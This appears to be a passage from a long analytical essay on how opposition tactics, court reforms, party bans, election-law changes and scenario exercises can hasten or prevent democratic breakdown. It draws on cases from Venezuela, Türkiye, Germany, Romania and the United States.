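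The study relies almost entirely on survey answers. Its one behavioral measure asked people to divide 50 cents with a stranger from the other party, which gives some indication of hostility but not of voting or violence. When the researchers retested ten of the more effective treatments two weeks later, the reductions in support for undemocratic practices had shrunk to an average of 7 percent of their original size. One short warning is therefore unlikely to have much lasting effect on voters. But party leaders and broadcasters repeat their warnings for years, and Biggs argues that experiments tend to underestimate the power of beliefs because beliefs are hard to change in an artificial setting. The lasting belief that Democrats stole the 2020 election suggests that repetition from a trusted leader can influence people far more than a single video.

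## Opposition tactics and the risk of hastening breakdown

An opposition that expects an elected leader to end democracy may try to remove that leader before the next election. Opponents of Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, backed a coup, an indefinite strike and an election boycott within four years, and he came out of each with more power. Some political scientists think such tactics help produce the dictatorship they are meant to prevent. But oppositions rarely risk a coup against a president they consider harmless, so the leaders who faced these tactics might have become dictators anyway.

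### Means and goals

Gamboa (2017), in *Opposition at the Margins*, classifies opposition tactics by their means and goals. Institutional means work through courts, legislatures and elections, while extra-institutional means work outside them. A moderate goal is to block the president's actions, and a radical goal is to end the presidency before its term is up.

| | Moderate goal | Radical goal |
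|---|---|---|
| Institutional means | Election campaigns, legislation, lobbying, lawsuits | Impeachment, recall referendums |
| Extra-institutional means | Protests, strikes or boycotts over a specific demand | Coups, guerrilla war, and protests, strikes or boycotts meant to force the president out |

Gamboa argues that opposition tactics speed up the erosion of democracy only when they combine extra-institutional means with a radical goal. A leader who wants to look democratic has no good excuse to jail legislators for delaying a bill. But after a failed coup, that leader can prosecute opponents and purge the army, and many moderate voters and foreign governments will accept it. The opposition then has fewer legislators, judges and officers on its side when the next power grab comes. Gamboa bases this argument on 88 interviews and archives from Venezuela and Colombia.

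### Venezuela from 2002 to 2015

Chávez won the presidency in 1998 and called elections for an assembly to write a new constitution. The opposition parties didn't coordinate their candidates and won only 5 percent of the assembly's seats, but they still had considerable power. By 2002 they held 48 percent of the seats in the new National Assembly, partly because some of Chávez's allies had defected, and 10 of the 20 Supreme Court justices supported them. Chávez's opponents also controlled most of the media and the state oil company, PDVSA, and had supporters in the army.

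In November 2001, Chávez decreed 49 laws, some of which tightened state control over land and the state oil company, PDVSA. Business leaders, the largest union confederation and media owners organized protests demanding his resignation, and in April 2002 opposition leaders turned a huge march into a coup. Their interim government closed the National Assembly and annulled the constitution. This divided the opposition, and Chávez was back in office within two days. His approval rose from 35 percent in February to 45 percent in June, and by September he had demoted, fired or retired about 200 officers.

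In December 2002, the opposition called a two-week general strike, then extended it indefinitely to force Chávez out. The strike cost the economy about $4.5 billion in two months and had faded by February. Chávez fired about 18,000 PDVSA employees and replaced them with loyalists, which gave him control of the oil revenue just as prices were rising. Support for the opposition fell from a little over 35 percent to below 30 percent. Gamboa thinks that before the strike the opposition was strong enough to push for an early presidential election. Afterwards it had to settle for a recall referendum, which the constitution already allowed.

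The government delayed the referendum until August 2004, by which time Chávez had increased social spending and regained popularity. He won, and the opposition's radical wing claimed fraud. Observers from the Organization of American States and the Carter Center, which had mediated between the two sides, endorsed the result. (Jennifer McCoy, of Somer and McCoy, directed the Carter Center's Americas program.)

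Venezuela's opposition parties withdrew from the 2005 legislative elections at the last minute, hoping to discredit Chávez so badly that he would resign. His allies won every seat, though polls suggested that the opposition could have won about 30 percent. The average time to pass a government bill fell from 217 days between 2000 and 2005 to 37 days between 2006 and 2010. The new assembly filled the Supreme Court and the electoral council with loyalists. In 2009 a referendum abolished presidential term limits.

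The boycott was the most clearly self-inflicted of these losses, because Chávez didn't have to do anything to cause it. Even so, 30 percent is slightly less than the one-third of seats that had given the opposition a say in who ran the oversight agencies. By taking part, the opposition would mainly have kept its power to delay bills.

According to Somer and McCoy, Venezuela's opposition learned from the boycotts. In 2015 its parties agreed on joint candidates and won a supermajority in the National Assembly, but this did not restore democracy. The Supreme Court, by then full of loyalists, declared the new assembly in contempt and annulled its laws. In the University of Notre Dame's *Lessons from Venezuela's democratic collapse*, Gamboa similarly concludes from the 2024 election that an opposition can win a vote under a highly authoritarian government, but that winning alone does not guarantee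 a transition.

### Colombia under Uribe

Álvaro Uribe, Colombia's president from 2002 to 2010, also tried to weaken the courts and congress and to stay for a third term. He was much more popular than Chávez, and his opponents held only about a quarter of the seats in congress. They relied mostly on delay. When Uribe proposed a referendum to shrink congress and elect a new one early, they demanded a roll-call vote on every question. Debates took about seven sessions instead of the usual one to four, and congress used the time to remove the early elections from the bill.

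The opposition then urged people not to vote in the referendum. This boycott succeeded because the measures needed a minimum turnout and most fell short of it. Venezuela's 2005 election had no such threshold, so the boycott there made it easier for Chávez's party to win.

Uribe's supporters introduced the bill for his third term in August 2008, and he needed to hold a referendum on it before December 2009. His opponents summoned officials to testify and forced repeated votes, including a roll call on whether to observe a minute's silence for a dead colleague. Congress did not pass the bill until September 2009. By then, his opponents had gathered evidence that its backers had broken the legal spending limits. The Constitutional Court used that evidence to strike the bill down three months before the presidential election, and Uribe left office.

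### Five presidents compared

Cleary and Öztürk, in *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?* (2022), extend the argument to five countries. They replace Gamboa's two distinctions with one, and count as radical any attempt to remove an incumbent by non-electoral means, even through a court. They chose countries with broadly similar institutions, so that institutional differences would not easily explain the different outcomes, and followed each incumbent from the first election victory.

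Oppositions are likely to begin cautiously, because nobody yet knows the leader's intentions and the next election offers a chance to win. They are more likely to turn radical after losing a second election, when another full term looks dangerous. This is roughly what happened in Venezuela, Türkiye and Thailand.

| Incumbent | Radical attempts to remove the incumbent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chávez, Venezuela, 1999–2009 | 2002–2007 | Incumbent established an authoritarian regime |
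| Erdoğan, Türkiye, 2002–2017 | 2008–2010 and 2015–2016 | Incumbent established an authoritarian regime |
| Thaksin, Thailand, 2001–2006 | 2006 | The army removed him |
| Morales, Bolivia, 2006–2019 | 2019 | He resigned after the army suggested it |
| Correa, Ecuador, 2007–2017 | None | Democracy survived |

Rafael Correa packed Ecuador's courts, prosecuted journalists and got congress to abolish term limits. Opposition leaders kept their protests focused on his policies. When a crowd chanted "Out, Correa, out!", Jaime Nebot, the mayor of Guayaquil, replied that they would have to remove him at the ballot box. Correa lost support during an economic downturn and decided not to run in 2017. His chosen successor, Lenín Moreno, then turned against him and restored the term limits. The opposition's restraint helped, but the opposition was also lucky that Moreno changed sides.

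The pattern in the table depends partly on Cleary and Öztürk's definition of breakdown, which includes the forced removal of an elected leader. Thailand and Bolivia are on the list because the radical attempts there succeeded. The definition is reasonable, but it means only Venezuela and Türkiye can show whether failed attempts help an incumbent become a dictator. Cleary and Öztürk also thought Bolivia's institutions were unlikely to recover soon, but Morales's party won an election in October 2020, and V-Dem's researchers count the country's democracy as restored.

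### Türkiye before and after 2010

Turkish secularists distrusted Recep Tayyip Erdoğan from the start. He had said in 1996 that "democracy is like a streetcar" and you get off when you reach your stop. During a dispute over the presidency in 2007, the army posted an ultimatum online. Erdoğan presented this as an attack on the will of the people, and his party's share of the vote rose from 34 to 47 percent in the next election.

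In 2008, after Erdoğan's party tried to lift a ban on headscarves in universities, the chief prosecutor asked the Constitutional Court to dissolve the party. The main opposition party supported the case, which failed by one vote. When rumors of a second case spread in 2010, the government proposed the constitutional package that helped it take over the courts. Many liberals backed the package because they thought the judges had overstepped their authority. Cleary and Öztürk concede that Erdoğan might have tried to take over the courts anyway, but doubt that he would have found so many allies.

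Gamboa's scheme would class the Turkish case as institutional and relatively safe because the prosecutor used a court. Türkiye therefore supports Cleary and Öztürk's broader definition of radical tactics, but South Korea counts against it. Lawmakers and judges there removed President Yoon midway through his term, and democracy survived. The outcomes probably differed because of what each leader had done. Yoon had sent soldiers into the legislature, and some of his own party's lawmakers voted to impeach him, whereas the Turkish prosecutor tried to ban a party that nearly half the voters had just chosen.

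After 2010 the main Turkish opposition parties were much more restrained. Somer (2025) recounts in *A Long Battle* that they declined to lead the huge antigovernment protests of 2013, saying they feared dividing the movement. In 2017 Erdoğan won 51.4 percent in a referendum on a powerful new presidency, after officials accepted ballot envelopes without the required stamp. The opposition refused calls to mobilize in the streets and instead appealed through official channels, but lost the appeal.

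Restraint by the main opposition parties could not stop others from acting radically. In July 2016, officers linked to the Gülen movement, a religious network once allied with Erdoğan, attempted a coup. All the opposition parties opposed it, but it still helped Erdoğan. His approval rose to 68 percent, and the government dismissed about 100,000 civil servants and jailed opposition politicians. Cleary and Öztürk count the attempt as radical opposition behavior. That makes Türkiye look like a country whose opposition brought on its own defeat, although its main opposition parties had been behaving much as Cleary and Öztürk recommend.

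The opposition's restraint produced some victories. Ekrem İmamoğlu won Istanbul in 2019, then won the rerun the authorities ordered by a wider margin. In the 2024 local elections, his party came first nationally with about 38 percent of the vote. The government jailed İmamoğlu in March 2025. Somer thinks the opposition relied too heavily on formal politics and missed chances to work with protest movements. His conclusion that it needs "extraordinary leaders and methods" is hard to reconcile with a simple rule of moderation.

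### Coups in democracy's name

Some oppositions hope that the army will remove a dangerous leader and then hand power back to the voters. Coup plotters increasingly promise to do this. Bermeo found that these "promissory coups" rose from 35 percent of successful coups against democracies before 1990 to 85 percent afterwards.

In eleven of the twelve cases Bermeo examined, the plotters eventually held elections. The wait ranged from five months in Honduras to more than six years in Gambia, Pakistan and Fiji. The plotters or their favored candidates won half of the elections that Western observers considered acceptable. Political rights and civil liberties improved substantially only in Lesotho.

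Thailand shows how an opposition can help bring about such a coup. In April 2006, opposition parties boycotted an election called by Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra, hoping to create a deadlock that would give the king grounds to intervene. The army seized power that September, and nearly all opposition groups supported its plan for a new political order. But voters returned Thaksin's allies to power in December 2007, and the conflict resumed. The army took over again in 2014, this time without promising elections.

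Dahl and Gleditsch found that coups make moves both toward and away from democracy more likely, and that popular mobilization affects the outcome. But in *Are coups good for democracy?*, Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues found that even coups against dictators produce new dictatorships more often than democracies. A coup against an elected leader is less likely to help democracy, because it overthrows a democratic government.

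### Shutdown fights in Washington

American Democrats have faced a milder version of the same choice over government funding. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so a minority can block a spending bill and force parts of the government to close. This is an institutional tactic, and Democrats used it to demand policy changes rather than Trump's removal. By Gamboa's reasoning, a shutdown should therefore carry little risk of hastening a breakdown.

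In March 2025, the administration was firing federal workers and refusing to spend money that Congress had approved. Fortune (2025) reported that many Democrats thought a shutdown would force Trump to negotiate, and were furious when Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, let a Republican funding bill pass. In his Senate speech *Government Funding*, Schumer (2025) argued that a shutdown would let Trump take even more power and speed up the cuts. Gamboa fears, on a larger scale, that confrontation would give an incumbent this kind of opportunity.

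Democrats did force a shutdown that fall over health insurance subsidies. It lasted 43 days and ended without the subsidies. The administration sent layoff notices to about 4,000 workers, much as Schumer had feared. But a judge blocked the layoffs, and the deal that reopened the government reversed them.

In January 2026, federal agents killed two American citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, during protests against immigration enforcement in Minneapolis. Somer and McCoy note that the Democrats, who had been divided the previous March, then united quickly behind clear demands. CBS News' *Trump signs bill funding DHS, ending record-breaking 76-day shutdown* reports that these included a ban on face masks for immigration agents and a warrant requirement for certain arrests. Funding for the Department of Homeland Security ran out on February 14, and most of the department went unfunded for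 76 days.

The Democrats did not get their reforms. Republicans eventually accepted a bill that funded the Department of Homeland Security except for its immigration agencies, and The Week's *DHS shutdown ends after 76 days, GOP climbdown* described this as a retreat. But the shutdown put little pressure on those agencies, because a 2025 law had already funded them. Democratic Senator Patty Murray had warned in January that a shutdown would do nothing to restrain them, and Senate Republican Leader's *In Two Record-Breaking Shutdowns, Senate Democrats Achieve No Policy Wins* cited her warning against her own party. Much of the harm fell on other government workers, and OPB's *Trump signs bill funding the Department of Homeland Security, ending record shutdown* (2026) reported that many struggled with bills or quit.

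### Would these leaders have become dictators anyway?

Oppositions may turn radical because an incumbent is already unusually dangerous. If so, radical tactics would go with breakdown even if they had no effect. Suppose that half of 100 backsliding leaders are determined autocrats, who end democracy 70 percent of the time, and that the other half are milder and end it 20 percent of the time. Oppositions use radical tactics against 40 of the 50 autocrats and 10 of the 50 milder leaders, and the tactics change nothing. The breakdown rates would be

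radical opposition: (40 × 0.7 + 10 × 0.2) ÷ 50 = 60 percent

moderate opposition: (10 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.2) ÷ 50 = 30 percent

If more ambitious leaders are more likely both to provoke radical tactics and to dismantle democracy, those tactics would appear to double the risk of breakdown even if they did no harm. Cleary and Öztürk's account makes this a serious worry, because the events they say triggered radical behavior include Chávez's decrees in 2001 and Morales's removal of term limits in 2017. They matched countries on their institutions but could not match them on their leaders' ambition.

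Gamboa's comparison answers part of this objection. In the early years Chávez was less popular than Uribe and faced a stronger opposition, so his starting position can't explain his success, though his intentions still could. Gamboa claims that Uribe was as willing as Chávez to erode democracy, which a Global Americans review lists among her boldest claims. Uribe's government did bribe legislators and spy on judges, but he obeyed the court that stopped him, and nobody knows whether Chávez would have done the same.

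The sequence of events in each country is better evidence than the correlation. Chávez could not have won every seat in 2005 if the opposition had run, however dangerous he was. He might have found another excuse to purge the army and the oil company, but probably not so soon or so thoroughly. Time matters because leaders become less popular, economies slow and allies defect. Uribe ran out of time, and Correa's opponents could still compete when his support fell.

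The cases therefore give good reason to avoid coups, indefinite strikes to oust a president, and boycotts of votes that low turnout cannot invalidate, at least while the opposition still holds seats, courts or offices it could lose. They are much weaker evidence that moderation is enough. Moderation did not stop Erdoğan, and Gamboa, in *How Oppositions Fight Back*, accepts that its success depends on strong support for democracy at home and abroad. She says this support was missing in El Salvador, where democracy eroded rapidly under President Nayib Bukele.

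A failed tactic can also make a real threat worse, which affects the earlier decision formula. There, r was the share of the risk that a measure removes. Suppose a strike has a 20 percent chance of ending the threat, but otherwise increases the risk of breakdown by half. On average,

r = (0.2 × 1) − (0.8 × 0.5) = −0.2

If r is negative, the strike cannot be justified, however likely breakdown is and however large the loss would be. The strike would need to succeed more than a third of the time just to avoid making things worse.

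This argument weakens when a breakdown is nearly certain. If the risk is already 90 percent, failure can't raise it by half, and the strike's 20 percent chance of success may look attractive. Oppositions that turn radical late may be reasoning this way. The title of Gamboa's interview with ECPS, *By the Time the Authoritarian Threat Becomes Evident, It's Usually Too Late*, suggests that she thinks oppositions often recognize the danger late. But oppositions that feel they have nothing left to lose can be wrong. Venezuela's opposition gave up its seats in 2005 and needed ten years to win back a majority.

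## Laws and plans prepared in advance

Oppositions that recognize a threat late have few good tactics left. Legislators can reduce that risk by fixing weak rules early, while the courts still work and nobody knows who will govern next. But they have to guess how future leaders will behave, and the next government inherits any powers they create.

### Militant democracy

The case for militant democracy goes back to Karl Loewenstein, a lawyer exiled from Nazi Germany. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937), he argued that fascism was less a set of beliefs than a technique for taking power, and that it worked because democracies gave fascists free speech, seats in parliament and legal protection while the fascists prepared to abolish all three. He wanted democracies to ban party militias, political uniforms and, if necessary, whole parties, even if this meant temporarily suspending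 some rights.

Loewenstein (1937), in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II*, reviewed countries that had defended themselves, beginning with Finland, a young republic with radicals on both the left and the right. Finland outlawed the far-right Lapua movement after a failed revolt in 1932 and remained a democracy.

The standard objection is that rulers can use such powers against anyone they call an enemy of democracy, as happened in Estonia. In March 1934 its head of government, Konstantin Päts, declared a state of emergency and banned a far-right veterans' movement that seemed likely to do well in the coming elections and might have ended democracy if it had won. Päts then ended democracy himself by postponing the elections, shutting down parliament and banning all parties, and he stayed in power until the Soviet occupation in 1940.

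Elected governments that stayed democratic have also taken precautions too far. e-flux's *Trump and the History of "Militant Democracy" in the US* summarizes an essay by the historian Udi Greenberg, who traces the influence of militant democracy on the American government during the Second World War, when the government held Japanese Americans and thousands of Latin American citizens in camps as a precaution. West Germany banned its Communist Party in 1956, when the party had little more than 2 percent of the vote, and West German courts convicted several thousand people in political cases against communists. Croce (2024) concludes in *Democracy constrained or militant* that the doctrine is a form of conservatism that can damage the democracy it is supposed to protect.

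Ginsburg and Huq (2018) worry in *Democratic Erosion and Militant Democracy* that techniques from the 1930s may not work against slow erosion. A ban suits a party that marches in uniform and announces its aims, but it is much less useful against a government that gradually changes the rules for appointing judges. They look to constitutional design to counter that threat.

### Protecting Germany's Constitutional Court

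Until late 2024, a simple majority in the Bundestag, Germany's lower house, could have packed the Federal Constitutional Court, because an ordinary law set the number of judges and divided the court into two panels. On December 19, 2024, the Bundestag wrote these rules into the constitution, so changing them now takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Brussels Signal (2024) reported that the amendment fixes the number of judges at 16, keeps each judge in office until parliament elects a successor, and lets the court set its own procedures, such as taking cases by importance instead of by date.

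The provision about the order of cases matters because procedural rules can paralyze a court without removing any judges. In December 2015, for example, Poland's governing party passed a law that made the country's constitutional tribunal hear cases in order of arrival, and many of them with at least 13 of its 15 judges.

The German drafters relied on what governments had done in Poland and Hungary, and on polls showing growing support for Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party. DW's *Germany moves to protect top court against far right* (2024) described the threat in those terms. The drafters had no document showing that anyone planned to pack the court. The amendment passed by 600 votes to 69, with support from the Social Democrats, Christian Democrats, Greens, Free Democrats and the Left, according to The Swiss Times' *Reform of the German Constitutional Court adopted* (2024).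 Hamenstädt's *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court* notes that the same parliament had voted down Chancellor Olaf Scholz's government three days earlier, so the parties were not inclined to cooperate.

The reform's rules apply to every party, so they also stop Christian Democrats and Social Democrats from packing the court. Brussels Signal presented the reform as established parties shutting out populists before an election in which they expected populists to do well, and that may describe some of the motives.

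The amendment left one large gap, because an ordinary law still sets the two-thirds majority that both chambers need to elect judges. The requirement forces the parties to agree on moderate candidates, but a simple majority could abolish it and choose the next judges alone. ConstitutionNet's *Resilience lite*, published while ministers were still working on drafts, gives a fair idea of how modest the project was. A reason for caution was that a party with just over a third of the seats can use the two-thirds rule to block every appointment. The reform addresses this by letting the other chamber elect a judge if the first fails to do so in time.

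If the vote on the amendment had come two months later, it would have needed support from the Left or the AfD. Those two parties together won more than a third of the Bundestag in the election of February 2025, leaving the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens seven seats short of two-thirds. The AfD did not cause the first deadlock over judges, which came that July. Many Christian Democrats refused to support a nominee of the Social Democrats, their coalition partners, and the Bundestag did not fill the vacancies until September.

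### The dispute over banning the AfD

Germany's constitution also allows a much harsher remedy, banning a party. The Constitutional Court can do this if the party's aims or its supporters' behavior threaten the free democratic order, and if the Bundestag, the Bundesrat (the chamber of state governments) or the federal government applies for a ban. Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026) notes that the court has banned only two parties in 75 years, a successor to the Nazi party in 1952 and the Communists in 1956. The court refused to ban the far-right National Democratic Party in 2017 because the party, although hostile to the constitution, was too weak to achieve its aims.

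Under Germany's 2017 test, a party can be banned only if it is strong enough to have a chance of achieving its aims. The AfD, which won more than ten million votes in February 2025, is strong enough. This leaves Germany in an awkward position, because banning a party of that size would deprive a large part of the electorate of its choice.

Most of the evidence is statements by AfD politicians. In May 2025, after a three-year review, the domestic intelligence agency classified the whole party as "confirmed right-wing extremist." It argued mainly that the party defines the German people by descent, and so treats citizens with family roots in Muslim countries as less than equal. This is evidence of contempt for equal rights, which German law counts as a threat to the constitutional order. It is weaker evidence that the AfD would stop holding elections, so a court could find the party unconstitutional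 without finding that it planned a democratic breakdown.

The AfD sued. According to the Cologne administrative court's preliminary decision, *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen* (VG Köln, 2026), the party argued that free speech protected the statements, that Christian Democrats had made similar ones, and that seven of its state branches had no classification. If Christian Democrats did make similar statements, that would be a good argument, because statements that ordinary parties also make have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and so barely help to identify an extremist party. Shelton and Hallam (2026), in *German intelligence must pause extremist label for AfD*, report that the court suspended the label on February 26. The judges saw signs of unconstitutional aims, such as demands to ban minarets, but could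 not establish on a quick review that these positions dominated the party.

Other courts have ruled against the AfD. On June 1, judges in Hanover refused the AfD's urgent request to stop the state of Lower Saxony from raising the level of its surveillance of the party, according to Lower Saxony's Interior Ministry (2026).

Calls to ban the AfD grew louder in the summer. n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026) reports that at least 1,051 jurists demanded immediate proceedings in an open letter. Defense Minister Boris Pistorius and Cem Özdemir, the premier of Baden-Württemberg, proposed proceedings against only the party's ethnic-nationalist wing, especially four eastern state branches. Neither expected the court to ban the entire party, according to n-tv's *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026).

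Opponents mostly doubt that a ban would work. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* reports that Boris Rhein, the premier of Hesse, warned that a case could take years and still fail, while Markus Söder, the leader of Bavaria's governing party, feared turning the AfD into a martyr. Frauke Rostalski, a legal scholar, argued that a ban would not remove the worries about migration and the economy that draw voters to the party. In a May 2026 poll, 47 percent of Germans opposed a ban and 38 percent supported one.

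The AfD then won 43.8 percent of the vote in the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt on September 6. Hendrik Wüst, the Christian Democratic premier of Germany's largest state, responded by calling for a joint federal and state working group to examine all legal options. Knauth (2026) reported in *Hamburg: IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss* that the country's interior ministers discussed the party in Hamburg in early December but agreed on no further steps. On December 6, *Schnieder will Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe zu AfD-Verbot* (2026) reported another push for a working group, four days before a meeting of state premiers. Alice Weidel, the AfD's co-leader, expects someone to apply for a ban in 2027, according to Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *„Sie werden es probieren* (2026).

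On December 8, the Saxony-Anhalt parliament elected the AfD's Ulrich Siegmund premier, making him the first far-right politician to lead a German state since the Second World War. Xinhua's *AfD wins first German state premiership in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026) reports that he got 44 of 83 votes in a secret ballot, although his party holds only 39 seats. At least five members of other parties therefore voted for him. He still needs votes from other parties to pass laws.

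The Bayerische Staatszeitung describes some less dramatic precautions that the federal government and the other states had taken by then. Decisions by the interior ministers used to require unanimity and now need only 13 of the 16 states, so one AfD minister can't block them. The Bundestag has also passed a new intelligence law that lets federal agencies share less with a state if there are concrete signs that cooperation would seriously harm vital security interests. These measures do nothing about the AfD's popularity, but they take little effort and will be useful whoever governs Saxony-Anhalt.

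The Cologne court begins its full hearing on March 10, 2027. Waiting for its ruling would give supporters of a ban better information and do fairly little harm, as long as the AfD doesn't gain enough votes in the Bundestag and Bundesrat to block an application. The party is still some way from having those votes. The federal government could also apply on its own, and Saxony-Anhalt has only four of the Bundesrat's 69 votes.

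### Romania's annulled presidential election

Romania's 2024 presidential election shows what can happen when a court improvises. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who had shown little support in polls, won the first round on November 24 with about 23 percent of the vote. The Constitutional Court confirmed that result on December 2, then annulled the whole election on its own initiative on December 6, when Romanians abroad were already voting in the runoff.

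The court relied on newly declassified intelligence files alleging covert online campaigns, foreign interference and illegal financing in Georgescu's favor (Romania Insider, *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic*). Georgescu had declared no campaign spending, which was hard to believe given his presence on TikTok. But the files did not show how many votes the alleged online campaigns had changed. Gabriel Elefteriu, a security analyst quoted by Brussels Signal (2025), said the files contained no concrete evidence of Russian interference or of credible links between Georgescu and Russia.

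The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, set general standards in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). It said a court should annul an election only in exceptional circumstances, under clear rules, and on evidence that the parties can challenge. Secret intelligence should not be the sole basis for the decision. The Council of Europe's *Conditions and legal standards that could permit a constitutional court to invalidate* (2025) stressed that the commission was not judging the Romanian case. Romania Insider and the Romanian rights group APADOR-CH, in its *Venice Commission*, nevertheless compared the Romanian ruling with the standards and concluded that it had broken several.

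In March 2025, the election authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun. George Simion, another nationalist, took 41 percent in the first round in May, more than the 37 percent he and Georgescu had won together in November. Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, then beat him in the runoff with about 54 percent. Simion asked the court to annul that result too, and the judges unanimously refused.

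Romania is still a democracy, and supporters of the annulment can reasonably say that it gave voters another chance to choose without the hidden campaign. But the annulment didn't shrink the nationalist vote, and it set a precedent that a worse court could use. Elena Lasconi, the pro-European candidate due to face Georgescu in the runoff, also lost her place and condemned the decision. It would have been better to pass a law before the election stating what evidence could justify an annulment and the deadline for ordering one.

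### The Electoral Count Reform Act

Before and on January 6, 2021, Trump pressed Vice President Mike Pence to reject electoral votes from states that Biden had won, and Republicans in seven states signed documents claiming to be the real electors. Both schemes relied on ambiguities in the Electoral Count Act of 1887. In December 2022, nearly two years before the next presidential election, Congress rewrote the law with votes from both parties.

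The Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 states that the vice president's role in the count is purely ceremonial. It makes one official in each state, normally the governor, responsible for certifying the electors by a fixed date, and gives candidates a fast route to federal court if that official certifies the wrong ones. It also repeals a vague provision that let state legislatures choose electors after a "failed" election.

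The change is clearest in the rule on objections. In 2021, one senator and one representative could make both chambers debate a state's votes. Now a fifth of each chamber must sign the objection, which means 20 senators when every seat is filled. About a dozen senators had planned to object in 2021, and only seven voted to reject Pennsylvania's votes after the attack on the Capitol. Under the new rule, they would have been too few to force a debate, as would the two Democrats who objected to Ohio's votes in 2005.

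When Congress passed the Electoral Count Reform Act in 2022, it didn't need to predict anyone's intentions, because the weakness in the old law and at least one person's willingness to use it were already on record. Congress also didn't know who would benefit. The first winner the act protected was Donald Trump, whose victory Kamala Harris certified on January 6, 2025, after losing to him. Nobody objected, so the act has not had a hard test. It also can't stop majorities in both chambers from rejecting valid votes on false grounds, or from repealing the act beforehand if the president signs the repeal.

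### Rehearsing a crisis

Organizers of scenario exercises try to find such weaknesses before anyone exploits them. The best-known American example is the Transition Integrity Project, which the law professor Rosa Brooks and the historian Nils Gilman founded to study how the 2020 election might go wrong. In June 2020, they brought together more than a hundred former officials, campaign veterans, journalists and academics for four online games. Teams played the two campaigns, elected officials of both parties, the civil service and the media. Most of the Republican participants were critics of Trump.

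Each game started from a different result. In one the outcome stayed unclear, in another Biden won clearly, in a third he won narrowly, and in the last Trump won the Electoral College but lost the popular vote. Only the clear Biden victory led to a fairly orderly transfer of power. The others brought street violence and a constitutional deadlock. In a report published that August, the organizers warned that there would be no decisive election night, that Trump would probably contest a defeat by legal and other means, and that the fight could last until January.

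The game in which Trump won caused the most trouble outside the project. In it, John Podesta, who had run Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, played Biden and refused to concede. His team encouraged Democratic governors to send rival electors, and three western states threatened to leave the union. In September 2020, Michael Anton, a former Trump White House official, cited the game in his essay "The Coming Coup?" as evidence that Democrats were preparing to seize power.

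The charge doesn't hold up, since conspirators would be unlikely to publish their plan, and players who make a move in a game haven't decided to make it in real life. But experienced Democrats had found it natural in the game to resist a lawful defeat, so Anton's readers, who already distrusted the other side, had some reason to be alarmed. An exercise meant to protect an election can deepen the mutual suspicion that makes people willing to break the rules first, particularly if nearly all the players come from one side.

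The election fell between the two Biden scenarios. Biden won the popular vote by 4.5 percentage points, but fewer than 45,000 votes in three states decided the Electoral College. The project correctly anticipated the false claims about late-counted mail ballots, the rival electors, the delayed transition and a contest that lasted into January. It did not foresee a mob breaking into the Capitol during the count. The large battles between rival crowds that the players imagined did not happen, and many Republican officials and judges refused to help Trump. In an exercise like this, a few people playing "Republican officials" can't represent thousands of county clerks, secretaries of state and judges who each decide for themselves.

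Brooks used the method again in 2024 with the journalist Barton Gellman. Their Democracy Futures Project, run with the Brennan Center for Justice, held five exercises that May and June with about 175 participants, including former governors, cabinet members and generals. This time the players assumed that a president had taken office and wanted to use the government against opponents. They found that such a president would have large advantages over anyone trying to enforce the law, because presidents can act first and courts are slow. In June 2025, Trump took control of California's National Guard over the governor's objections, and much of the legal fight took place with troops already in Los Angeles.

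The German Thüringen-Projekt was similar to a legal audit. From 2023, researchers at Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, interviewed officials and legal experts in the state of Thuringia and asked what an authoritarian party could do with limited power there. One of their warnings was that the largest party had the right to nominate the president of a new state parliament at its first session, but it was unclear when other parties could propose someone else. The researchers recommended a simple clarification, but the parliament didn't adopt it before the election.

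The AfD came first in that September's election. Its oldest member, who chaired the opening session, refused to let the majority vote on changing the rule, and the session broke down in shouting. The state's constitutional court ruled for the majority the next day, and the day after that the parliament elected a Christian Democrat as its president. The researchers had identified the exact weakness, but the damage was small because the court settled the dispute quickly.

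None of these exercises produced a probability, even when their results came true. Three of the Transition Integrity Project's four games ended in crisis, but that doesn't mean that the risk of a crisis was 75 percent. The organizers chose the starting points because they were worrying, and didn't draw them at random from possible elections. For each starting point,

chance of reaching a crisis this way = chance of the starting point × chance that it leads to a crisis

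A game gives no information about how likely a bad starting point is, and only a little about how likely it is to lead to a crisis, because a single run with different players might have ended differently. Suppose that each of the three bad starting points leads to a crisis half the time. The risk of a crisis is then 30 percent if there is a 60 percent chance that one of them occurs, but 5 percent if there is a 10 percent chance. The games would look the same in both cases. Like any vivid story, they can also raise participants' estimates of the risk without adding evidence.

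These exercises are better for working out practical questions, such as who would have to sign a document and what happens if that person refuses. The answers can justify fixing a law or plan even if people disagree about how likely democratic collapse is.

### Four tests for preparing early

Four tests help separate precautions that most people could accept from those that need strong evidence. Can people reverse the measure if it is a mistake? Does it bind every party equally? Could a hostile government misuse it? Would it be worth having even if the threat were not real?

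| Measure | Reversible? | Binds every party equally? | Open to misuse? | Worth having if the threat was unreal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German court amendment | Only by a two-thirds majority | Yes | A little; it could also protect judges loyal to a hostile government | Yes |
| Ban on the AfD | Barely | The rule does, but the ban hits one party | Yes, if the government also controlled the court | No |
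| Romania's annulment | No, though voters got a new election | No; it cost two candidates their places in the runoff | Yes | No |
| Electoral Count Reform Act | Yes, by ordinary law | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Scenario exercises | Mostly, but published findings stay public | Depends on who takes part | A little; they can point out weaknesses | Usually, if they are cheap and include both sides |

The tests can conflict. The American act is easy to reverse if it proves to be a mistake, but a hostile government with a majority could also remove it. The German amendment is stronger because it is harder to undo. Permanence is mostly an advantage for a neutral rule about how many judges a court has, but a serious drawback for a ban on a party.

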